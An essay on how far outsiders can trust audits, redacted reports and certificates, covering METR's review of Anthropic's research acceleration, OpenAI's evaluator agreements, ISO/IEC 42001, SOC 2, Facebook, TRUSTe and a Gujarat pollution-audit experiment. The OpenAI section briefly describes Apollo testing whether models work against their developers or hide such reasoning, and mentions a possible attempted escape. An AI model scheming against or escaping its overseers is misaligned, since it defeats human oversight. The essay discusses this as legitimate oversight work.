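Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. A reader could easily have taken the August statement as reassurance that this threshold was still some way off. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and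 Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had.

Outsiders had some grounds for suspicion earlier. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that each new line was as useful as an old one and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and nobody outside the company can easily test the assumption about code quality. A researcher's output also differs from the company's overall rate of progress, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing time.

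METR's inspection compared what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately, which neither model testing nor public statistics could have done. It did not expose a lie, but a user who had relied on the August statement would now know to treat the next such statement more carefully and to ask how far below the threshold the company's own estimate was.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could not veto METR's report or rewrite its conclusions, but it could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

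METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. Cotra says METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

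Earlier redactions had mattered less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato wrote that it had left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of these omissions had affected METR's conclusions. Readers who doubted the GPT-5 evaluation could examine the main evidence, which they often can't do for METR's findings about Anthropic.

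A report with no redactions may still depend on hidden evidence, because a company can leave that evidence out of the report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an example. Anthropic's February report contained no redactions on which Anthropic wanted METR's opinion, but it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which readers could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

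Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that its November redactions made METR's work harder to check. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then wrote to the company about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. She wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." She called this a trade-off that the company was continuing to assess.

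Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one. If AI progress is already dangerously fast, as Amodei has argued, publishing a guide to speeding it up would be irresponsible. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and the letter describes the information as "highly commercially sensitive" before it mentions other developers. An outsider cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which it removed to protect that lead.

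### Evidence, and testimony that evidence exists

METR's chart of AECI scores is evidence the public can examine. An outside statistician can fit a different line to it, drop a doubtful model or change the starting date, and publish a rebuttal. When METR reports that it saw other measures and found them informative, the public has only METR's testimony that this evidence exists. People can ask whether METR is competent and honest, but they have no data to reanalyze.

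The chart also depends partly on testimony, since the scores for unreleased models come from Anthropic. The difference still matters, because other people can find mistakes in METR's analysis of the scores, while only METR and Anthropic can check its reading of the hidden measures.

The published benchmark estimates range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only this evidence could suspect an acceleration but could not be confident of its size. METR's conclusion that the rate had roughly doubled depends heavily on unpublished information, and its guess that AI was responsible for most of the increase depends on it even more.

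For these conclusions, the ceiling of 1/c applies in full, where c is the chance that the auditor would have reported the same thing even if it were false. Honest misjudgment is a more obvious worry here than pressure from the company. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Some members of METR's team were not persuaded by the majority's view. An outside expert might agree with them but can't check, because the evidence is redacted.

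It is also hard to say which way any pressure would have pushed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out. Investors might welcome faster progress, but the finding also made the company's August statement look too reassuring. Anthropic now says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Its staff know the hidden evidence better than anyone, so this agreement mildly supports the conclusions, but it is not independent confirmation.

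Outsiders can at least check whether a hidden conclusion fits what they can see. Cotra, who works at METR but had not read the unredacted version, estimated what it would take for AI to double the rate of progress:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty, she used a range of two to three times.
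2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where both matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same. Doubling or tripling the rate therefore takes four or nine times the labour.
3. As researchers use up the easier discoveries, they need still more labour to keep up the pace, so she settled on a figure of about ten.

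In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But the staff voted with emoji on the messaging service Slack, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and Cotra stresses that her figure could be far off. The agreement makes a doubling somewhat more believable, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

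In September Cotra argued that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Six weeks later, she called her colleagues' largely redacted report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. These positions are compatible, because she knows the people who did the work and can judge how careful they are, so their testimony gives her a good deal of evidence. Most readers have never heard of them and should change their views less than she did.

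### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a pledge it had made under a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

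Under the agreements, each organisation gets access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". Access on these terms may be enough to answer a question the auditor already has, but it is less likely to turn up something nobody thought to ask about, as an employee browsing old messages might. The difference in access between the two companies may be smaller in practice, though, since Anthropic could decline METR's requests during the acceleration study.

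The organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work will probably do the least for outsiders who doubt OpenAI's claims.

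Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, assessing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did plan it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Stating the claims beforehand is a strength because OpenAI can't redefine success after seeing the results. The third claim is especially easy to test, since a single confirmed attempt would refute it.

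Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. That restriction is sensible but hard to enforce, because evidence that embarrasses a company will often be confidential. It is more useful that Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

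Under the most unusual term, Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees tell it unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

This rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and pass on rumours, and an attestation turns a casual remark into a formal claim for which OpenAI can be held responsible. But auditors talk to staff largely to find out where their accounts differ from the company's. If an employee told Apollo that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation, which OpenAI denies, the company would presumably refuse to attest to it. Apollo could then publish the claim only with other proof, which might not exist if the lawyers had put nothing in writing.

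The right to report a refusal reduces the problem, because readers who know that OpenAI has declined to confirm something can draw their own conclusions. How much they can infer depends on how specific Apollo's explanation is. "OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account of an attempted escape" would be alarming, whereas "OpenAI declined one attestation" could refer to almost anything.

Anthropic's terms for the acceleration study appear less restrictive on this point. METR could publish the researcher's remark about hiring, for instance, without establishing whether it was true. But Anthropic could have redacted such remarks, and it was free to remove evidence for any conclusion. Neither company lets its auditor publish everything it learns, and it would be unreasonable to expect that. Readers mainly need the auditor to be able to tell them when something is missing and how much it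 matters.

### Making up for hidden evidence

METR's table of withheld evidence is the easiest remedy. It prevents a company from removing material without readers knowing, and it lets a legislator or journalist ask for a particular item instead of objecting to secrecy in general. But readers who know that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress still do not know how fast that progress was. Such a table is most useful when it shows, for each item, which conclusion depends on it and whether that conclusion would hold without it.

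To write those entries, the auditor has to see both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document. METR has had this kind of access for some time. Anthropic shared both drafts with it for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Readers still have to accept the auditor's opinion about what matters, but not the company's.

A second auditor could read the same hidden evidence and publish its own conclusion. This would help most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was here. If two teams working independently both concluded that progress had doubled, it would be much less likely that METR's majority had misread the data. If they disagreed, the public would learn how uncertain the matter was. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions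 with Hugging Face. Since incomplete records would mislead both auditors, the second team should be able to ask for different records and try the unreleased models itself.

Giving legislators confidential access would add readers who don't depend on the company for future access. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is a much weaker argument against confidential access than against publication, because a parliamentary committee does not train AI models. White's letter gives no separate reason for refusing the committee private access, beyond the sensitivity of the information. Anthropic might fairly worry about leaks, since several members and their staff could see the material and a leak can't be undone. A secure reading room, with no copies and few readers, would reduce that risk.

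Members of Parliament would also need help understanding what they read. The committee could ask the UK AI Security Institute to examine the evidence on its behalf, and White's letter praises the company's existing work with the institute. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary, and a subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent. Brundage and colleagues go further for AAL-3 audits, proposing that an oversight body routinely receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself.

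Such a committee could tell the public whether METR had described the hidden evidence fairly. The public would still have to take the committee's word for it, but the committee would have different loyalties from METR, and the two would be unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

Anthropic could agree to release most of the redacted evidence to the public after, say, two years, because details of training methods lose much of their commercial value as rivals catch up. In the meantime, METR could publish a hash of its full report so that readers could later confirm that nobody had altered it. The release would come too late for anyone deciding what to believe about Anthropic's research in 2026, but METR would write its conclusions knowing that outsiders could later check them.

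## Certificates and seals

Most users will never read an audit report as long as METR's, so companies often show them a certificate or seal instead. These are simple to understand, but users can easily assume they cover more than they do.

### From a standard to a certificate

Certification to an international standard usually works like this:

1. A standards body publishes a list of requirements.
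2. A company adopts them, decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, and hires a certifier.
3. The certifier's auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
4. The company corrects any failures, and someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
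5. The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the certifier can suspend the certificate if they find serious problems.

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check whether certifiers are competent and impartial, and sometimes watch their auditors at work. An accredited certifier is not allowed to design a company's management system and then certify it. A user who has never heard of a certifier can get some reassurance by checking that it is accredited. But accreditation bodies don't repeat the certifier's audits, so they can miss a careless one, and accreditation doesn't broaden the scope of a narrow audit.

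AI developers can promise outside assessments without using accredited assessors. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who may carry them out. A rigorous assessment and a feeble one could therefore both satisfy it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits, so she would profit from stricter rules, but readers don't have to take her company's word for the gap. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

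### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI work. A certified company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, make named staff responsible, audit itself, and fix problems. The standard sets no pass mark for a model, and the company largely decides for itself how much risk to accept.

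An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is decent evidence that a company has a documented process for managing AI risks and that outsiders check the process every year, but it is very weak evidence about how a model will behave under attack. SimeonOnSecurity, a security blog, compares the standard with ISO 27001, its equivalent for information security, whose certified companies still suffer break-ins.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had issued it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under accreditation from ANAB. Eighteen months later, Anthropic published its mistaken count of three hacking incidents. Schellman may still have done its job well, since the incidents happened after the audit. The standard requires a way of investigating failures and correcting mistakes, and a company that runs an incomplete search, finds the gap and searches again may well satisfy it.

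Anthropic would have been about equally likely to hold the certificate whether its count was right or wrong, so the certificate was almost no evidence that the count was right. The same is true of most claims about a particular model's safety. Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since January 2025 without needing a new certificate for any of them.

Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* describes a working group's proposal for broader certification, which would cover both a company's management and its products. The group acknowledged that the field first needs clearer standards for AI systems. Desai mentions a recent offering that partly does this by pairing SOC 2, an older kind of report on data controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves technical tests and retesting every quarter. Quarterly tests could catch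 some of the changes that a three-year certificate misses, though they have the same limits as other tests on models.

### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an accountancy firm's opinion, given under rules set by the American Institute of CPAs, though companies often advertise it as a certificate. The company describes its system and the controls that protect customers' data, and asserts that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The accountants give their opinion on these claims. The report always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing accuracy, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

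Suppose a developer promises to delete conversations after thirty days. A Type II report would be good evidence that it keeps the promise if the developer had listed deletion as a control and the accountants had tested it, including for backups, on the product that consumers use. If the report covered only the security of a separate product for businesses, it would be almost irrelevant. The developer could put the same badge on its website in both cases. It would normally show the full report only to business customers who agreed to keep it confidential, so ordinary users couldn't find out what the accountants had tested.

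### PwC's assessments of Facebook

An assessment that starts from the company's own description can miss a serious failure, as one did at Facebook. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made final in 2012, required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. According to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then harvested the data of 87 million users. Facebook knew about the problem during the period that PwC assessed.

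Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* quotes an important qualification in PwC's opinion, which was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". This means Facebook described its own controls and PwC assessed whether they were working. Until 2015, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends. A researcher's app did this, and the data then went to Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's rules. Facebook's controls over what apps could collect might have worked exactly as intended while this data was being collected.

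The misuse also took place outside Facebook, so PwC would have found it hard to discover without being told. PwC's public report doesn't make clear whether Facebook told the auditors.

The FTC's order left PwC free to examine outside companies. As EPIC notes, it expressly barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access third parties had to users' data and what Facebook did to check on them. An assessor who started from the order could have picked some apps and asked where the data they collected had gone, which might have exposed Cambridge Analytica.

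Facebook kept citing the favourable audits after the scandal broke. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing that the audits "have not found material issues with our privacy programs". That was true, but the audits would probably have been just as favourable whether or not an app had leaked a huge amount of data. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the terms so that future assessors had to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely primarily on what Facebook's managers asserted.

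### The allegations against Delve

PwC did carry out an assessment, whereas Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through compliance audits, has been accused of helping customers obtain reports with hardly any audit behind them. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors, who then approved them without proper checks. The reports in question included SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

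Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Inc. reports that several customers have announced they are moving to rival services. Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. These departures don't show that Delve faked anything, since customers and investors may cut ties to protect their own reputations.

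Honest auditors also use templates, so similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, and Delve's explanation of it is reasonable. The allegation that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions is much more serious. If it is true, the reports would have been favourable whatever the customers did, so they were worthless as evidence.

The case also shows why a bad report can be hard to detect. According to Captain Compliance, which itself sells compliance services, the accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of confidential draft reports, and someone analysed 494 SOC 2 reports together. A business that receives one supplier's report in confidence can't make that comparison. IANS points out that the business may still be liable if it relied on a bad report.

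### Who seeks a seal

A seal can mislead even if the certifier never fakes a report, because companies choose whether to apply for the seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied TRUSTe, whose privacy seal was then the best known on the web. He compared its list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave a new email address to each site it visited and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware.

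By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5 per cent). Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. A test email address given to one certified site, which offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week.

The seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so seeing it should have slightly lowered a visitor's confidence that a site was safe, from 97.5 to 94.6 per cent.

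Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A shop that everyone already trusts gains little from a seal, but a dubious one may gain many customers, so if both can get it easily, the dubious shops will apply more often. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and the sites it certified paid its fees. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 onwards, it received 3,416 complaints and decided that none required a site to change anything.

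The trustworthiness of TRUSTe's certified sites declined gradually. Of the 28 sites that held TRUSTe's seal in January 1998, none later counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less respectable sites could exploit until users noticed. He had only recent data on the sites' behaviour, so he had to assume that it had not changed.

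TRUSTe's certified sites also tended to be more complex, with more features that could fail a test. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated effect was smaller but still statistically significant. Another objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. On this view, the seal was accurate and visitors misunderstood it. That is a better defense of TRUSTe's honesty than of its usefulness, because visitors relied on the seal as a general sign of good practice. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he was not a neutral judge of which tests mattered.

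In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a certifier with that failure rate may still be rejecting the wrong applicants, and a site can change its privacy policy without sending less email. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

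A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy. This rate was lower than among uncertified sites, but with so few certified sites the difference was not statistically significant. Among complex sites alone, certified sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The detailed checks also made BBBOnLine slow, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

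The same could happen with AI certificates, since a developer whose reputation has just suffered has more reason than its rivals to want one. Whether that makes the certificate misleading depends on how hard the audit is to pass, because a demanding audit can turn away undeserving developers that an easy one would attract.

### How users respond to labels

Websites kept paying for TRUSTe's seal for years, which suggests that it made visitors trust the sites more. Experiments on AI labels have mostly found that the labels also increase trust.

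Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. The study used a real Swiss label, which companies can earn through a third-party audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated their trust in imaginary AI systems from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones, such as choosing music.

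Since the same people rated each system twice, some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noted that the label didn't cover how often the AI was right and worried that it could lead to "blind trust".

A pre-registered online study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. That exception makes sense, since a seal from an unknown issuer gives people little reason to change their minds. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which reviews the mixed evidence, mentions an older study of labels that also found no effect, perhaps because participants didn't know or understand the label.

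*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to screen applicants. In a study of 128 people, those who saw a label for trustworthy AI rated the system's competence almost one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who didn't. In another study, of 232 people, a simple label raised this rating by 2.1 points, and a label that also listed seven principles from European guidelines raised it by 2.6.

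The list told people what the label was supposed to cover, so it was reasonable to give it some weight. But it contained no evidence of how well anyone had checked the system, and a certifier could easily add such a list to a lax label. Participants in both samples were also young and mostly German, and were recruited through social media and direct messages.

Labels can also affect trust in products that don't have them. In a third study by de Almeida and colleagues, with 846 people who mostly lived in Britain, seeing a labelled system made people trust an unlabelled one less. The researchers told participants that the unlabelled system had no certificate, and people may judge such systems less harshly when they aren't told. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light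 labels for trustworthiness. People trusted products with better grades more, but they rated unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate grade, whereas Grossman's apple buyers assume that a box is empty if the seller says nothing about it. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that expected a bad grade would therefore do better to avoid the label.

The wording of a label can also affect what people think of an AI system's motives. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines that called car AI either "trustworthy" or "reliable". "Trustworthy" made no significant difference to how people judged particular driving scenarios, but it did make the AI seem more benevolent. A certifier that had tested only whether the car braked in time would have no evidence of benevolence, so calling the AI "reliable"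 would be more honest.

*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports experiments with 203 Germans. For low-risk AI, certificates for a company's management system, rather than for the product itself, seemed to improve people's perceptions most. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but understood these seals least.

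People say they want outside checks. In the Swiss survey, 81 per cent preferred an AI system with a label and only 6 per cent preferred one without. The people interviewed wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company. OwnYourAI, summarising a study of experts and lay users, reports that both groups wanted mandatory certification and real-world testing for high-risk AI. But people give up nothing by stating a preference in a survey, so these answers don't show how much they would pay or how long they would wait for a better-checked product.

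### Whether labels raise trust only where it is deserved

Most of these experiments can't show whether people's trust was deserved, because the AI systems were imaginary. In one experiment that comes closer, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, and the researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, average trust before use was 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without, and people with a certified system were also slightly less vigilant. Before using their system, participants couldn't know how reliable it was, so the certificate raised trust in unreliable systems too.

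Once people had used the system, its actual reliability mattered most. When a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified, which further reduced their trust in it. The certificate did help in one way, by making people with an unreliable system more likely to follow its advice when the advice was correct.

Experience can correct misplaced trust in an AI system when people can see its mistakes, but not misplaced trust in a promise to delete conversations, which users have no way to check.

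To test whether a label helps with claims like that, researchers would need real claims that they knew to be true or false, and real audits that could go wrong. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) offers a partial template, in which people choose among ten AI systems with full or partial information about their quality. A study of labels could build on it as follows.

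Researchers set up forty small chatbot services, all of which promise to delete conversations. Twenty do so, and the other twenty secretly keep them. (The conversations are invented, so nobody's privacy suffers.) Two audit teams, who don't know which services are which, then check all forty. One team creates test accounts and searches the backups, while the other reads the privacy policy and interviews a manager. Suppose the results are:

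| Audit | Honest services passed | Dishonest services passed | Chance that a passed service is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of test accounts and backups | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 95% |
| Policy and interview only | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 53% |

Members of the public, who know that half the services are dishonest, then bet small sums on whether particular services delete conversations. Some see no seal. Others see a seal from one of the two audits, and half of these people also read one sentence on what the auditors did. The seal looks the same for both audits. Another group learns that the company behind a service has previously published a wrong count of its security incidents.

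People who see only the seal can't tell the two audits apart, so they will probably bet about the same on both. Those who read the description should bet heavily on services that passed the search and treat the others as little better than a coin toss. If they bet heavily on both kinds of service, the seal raises trust whether or not that trust is deserved, and a one-sentence explanation of the audit isn't enough to fix the problem.

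## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In a study like that, the researchers would hire both audit teams, and neither team would lose anything by failing a chatbot. Real AI developers, by contrast, usually decide whether to let auditors in, sometimes pay them, and need not invite them back. Even a skilled auditor with good access may therefore hesitate to report what it has found, in which case premise 3 of the argument from audit fails.

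### Four parts of independence

An auditor's independence depends on at least four things:

- Money: who pays for the work, and whether they could stop paying after a bad report.
- Selection: who picks the auditor, and who can turn it away.
- Social ties: whether the auditors are friends, former colleagues or would-be colleagues of the people they are checking.
- Freedom to publish: whether the auditor can release its findings without the company's permission.

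An auditor can be financially independent of a company that chose it, or be paid by a company that had no say in choosing it. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it works there at Anthropic's invitation. National banks in the United States pay fees that fund their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about auditors who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these auditors to have full editorial control and pay that doesn't depend on their findings. They say AI companies should not own or govern the auditors, or do other significant business with them. They also want the auditors to keep their funding if a report is unflattering, and to be protected from retaliatory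 lawsuits. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and other groups that would get more work if companies agreed to the conditions. The conditions are sensible, but they let companies choose their own auditors.

### Why an auditor might please its client

When a company issues bonds, it usually pays a credit rating agency to grade them. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, the agency's customer is the company it is judging. The investors who rely on the grade, and who most need it to be honest, pay nothing.

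Let V be the profit that an auditor expects from keeping a client happy, q the chance that somebody later exposes a false approval, and L what exposure would cost the auditor. Approving a false claim is profitable whenever:

V > q × L

Suppose a satisfied client is worth $500,000 to the auditor over the next few years, and exposure for a false approval would cost it $5 million. If one false approval in twenty comes to light, the expected cost is $250,000, so the auditor still profits from leniency. If one in five comes to light, the expected cost is $1 million, which is more than the client is worth. For many claims about AI, the chance of exposure is probably very small, because anyone exposing a false approval would need the same access as the auditor.

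Few auditors would make this calculation consciously, but companies that can choose their auditor will still tend to hire those who sincerely believe that companies like theirs are doing fine. Stricter auditors will get less work. Max Bazerman and his co-authors have also argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions evidence from credit ratings. Two agencies rated the same companies, but one charged the issuers and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake. That fits the theory, although the two agencies may have differed in other ways. Duflo and colleagues got much better evidence by changing auditors' incentives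 directly.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must file an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays private auditors, who visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator had strong formal safeguards: it recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for filing false reports. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees, then about $200–$300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

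With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in 2009 and 2010 for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
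3. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, went back and re-measured a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter got 35,000.

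Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check. In 29 per cent of cases there, the auditor had reported pollution below the legal limit when it was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than an implausibly clean result.

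Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 per cent. If auditors passed clean factories as often as before, the likelihood ratio of a favourable reading rose about fivefold. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most.

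Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that it reported more truthfully at factories that had not hired it. So the old system's false readings weren't just the work of a few crooked firms. To judge a particular audit, it helped to know who had hired the auditor as well as the auditor's general reputation.

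The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got all four at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. A factory could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the measurements, and if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy further improved their reports in the second year.

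### Which claims about AI can be measured twice

An engineering college can repeat an auditor's measurement at the same factory chimney ten days later. A second team can also re-check some claims about AI. If an auditor reports that a model failed a set of hacking tasks, the team can give the same tasks to the same saved version of the model. To re-check a promise to delete conversations, it can open new test accounts. Re-checking a random fifth of an auditor's findings would be enough to make carelessness risky, because the auditor wouldn't know in advance which fifth.

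METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is harder to re-check. No instrument measures the speed of research, and METR's own team disagreed about the evidence. A second team could have estimated 1.4 times as fast without either team being careless or dishonest. Claims about why managers made a decision are even harder to re-check, because a second team would depend on the same memories and files as the first.

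Paying auditors of catastrophic risk for accuracy could even do harm. In Gujarat, accuracy meant agreement with the second measurement. An auditor who earned more by agreeing with a second auditor would have an incentive to guess the other's conclusion, and both might move towards the conventional view.

Gujarat's regulator also had powers that nobody has over most AI audits. A factory that filed no report risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, though about three in ten still didn't file. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year, so assigning auditors at random mattered. Random assignment would change much less with three AI auditors who all know the developer's staff.

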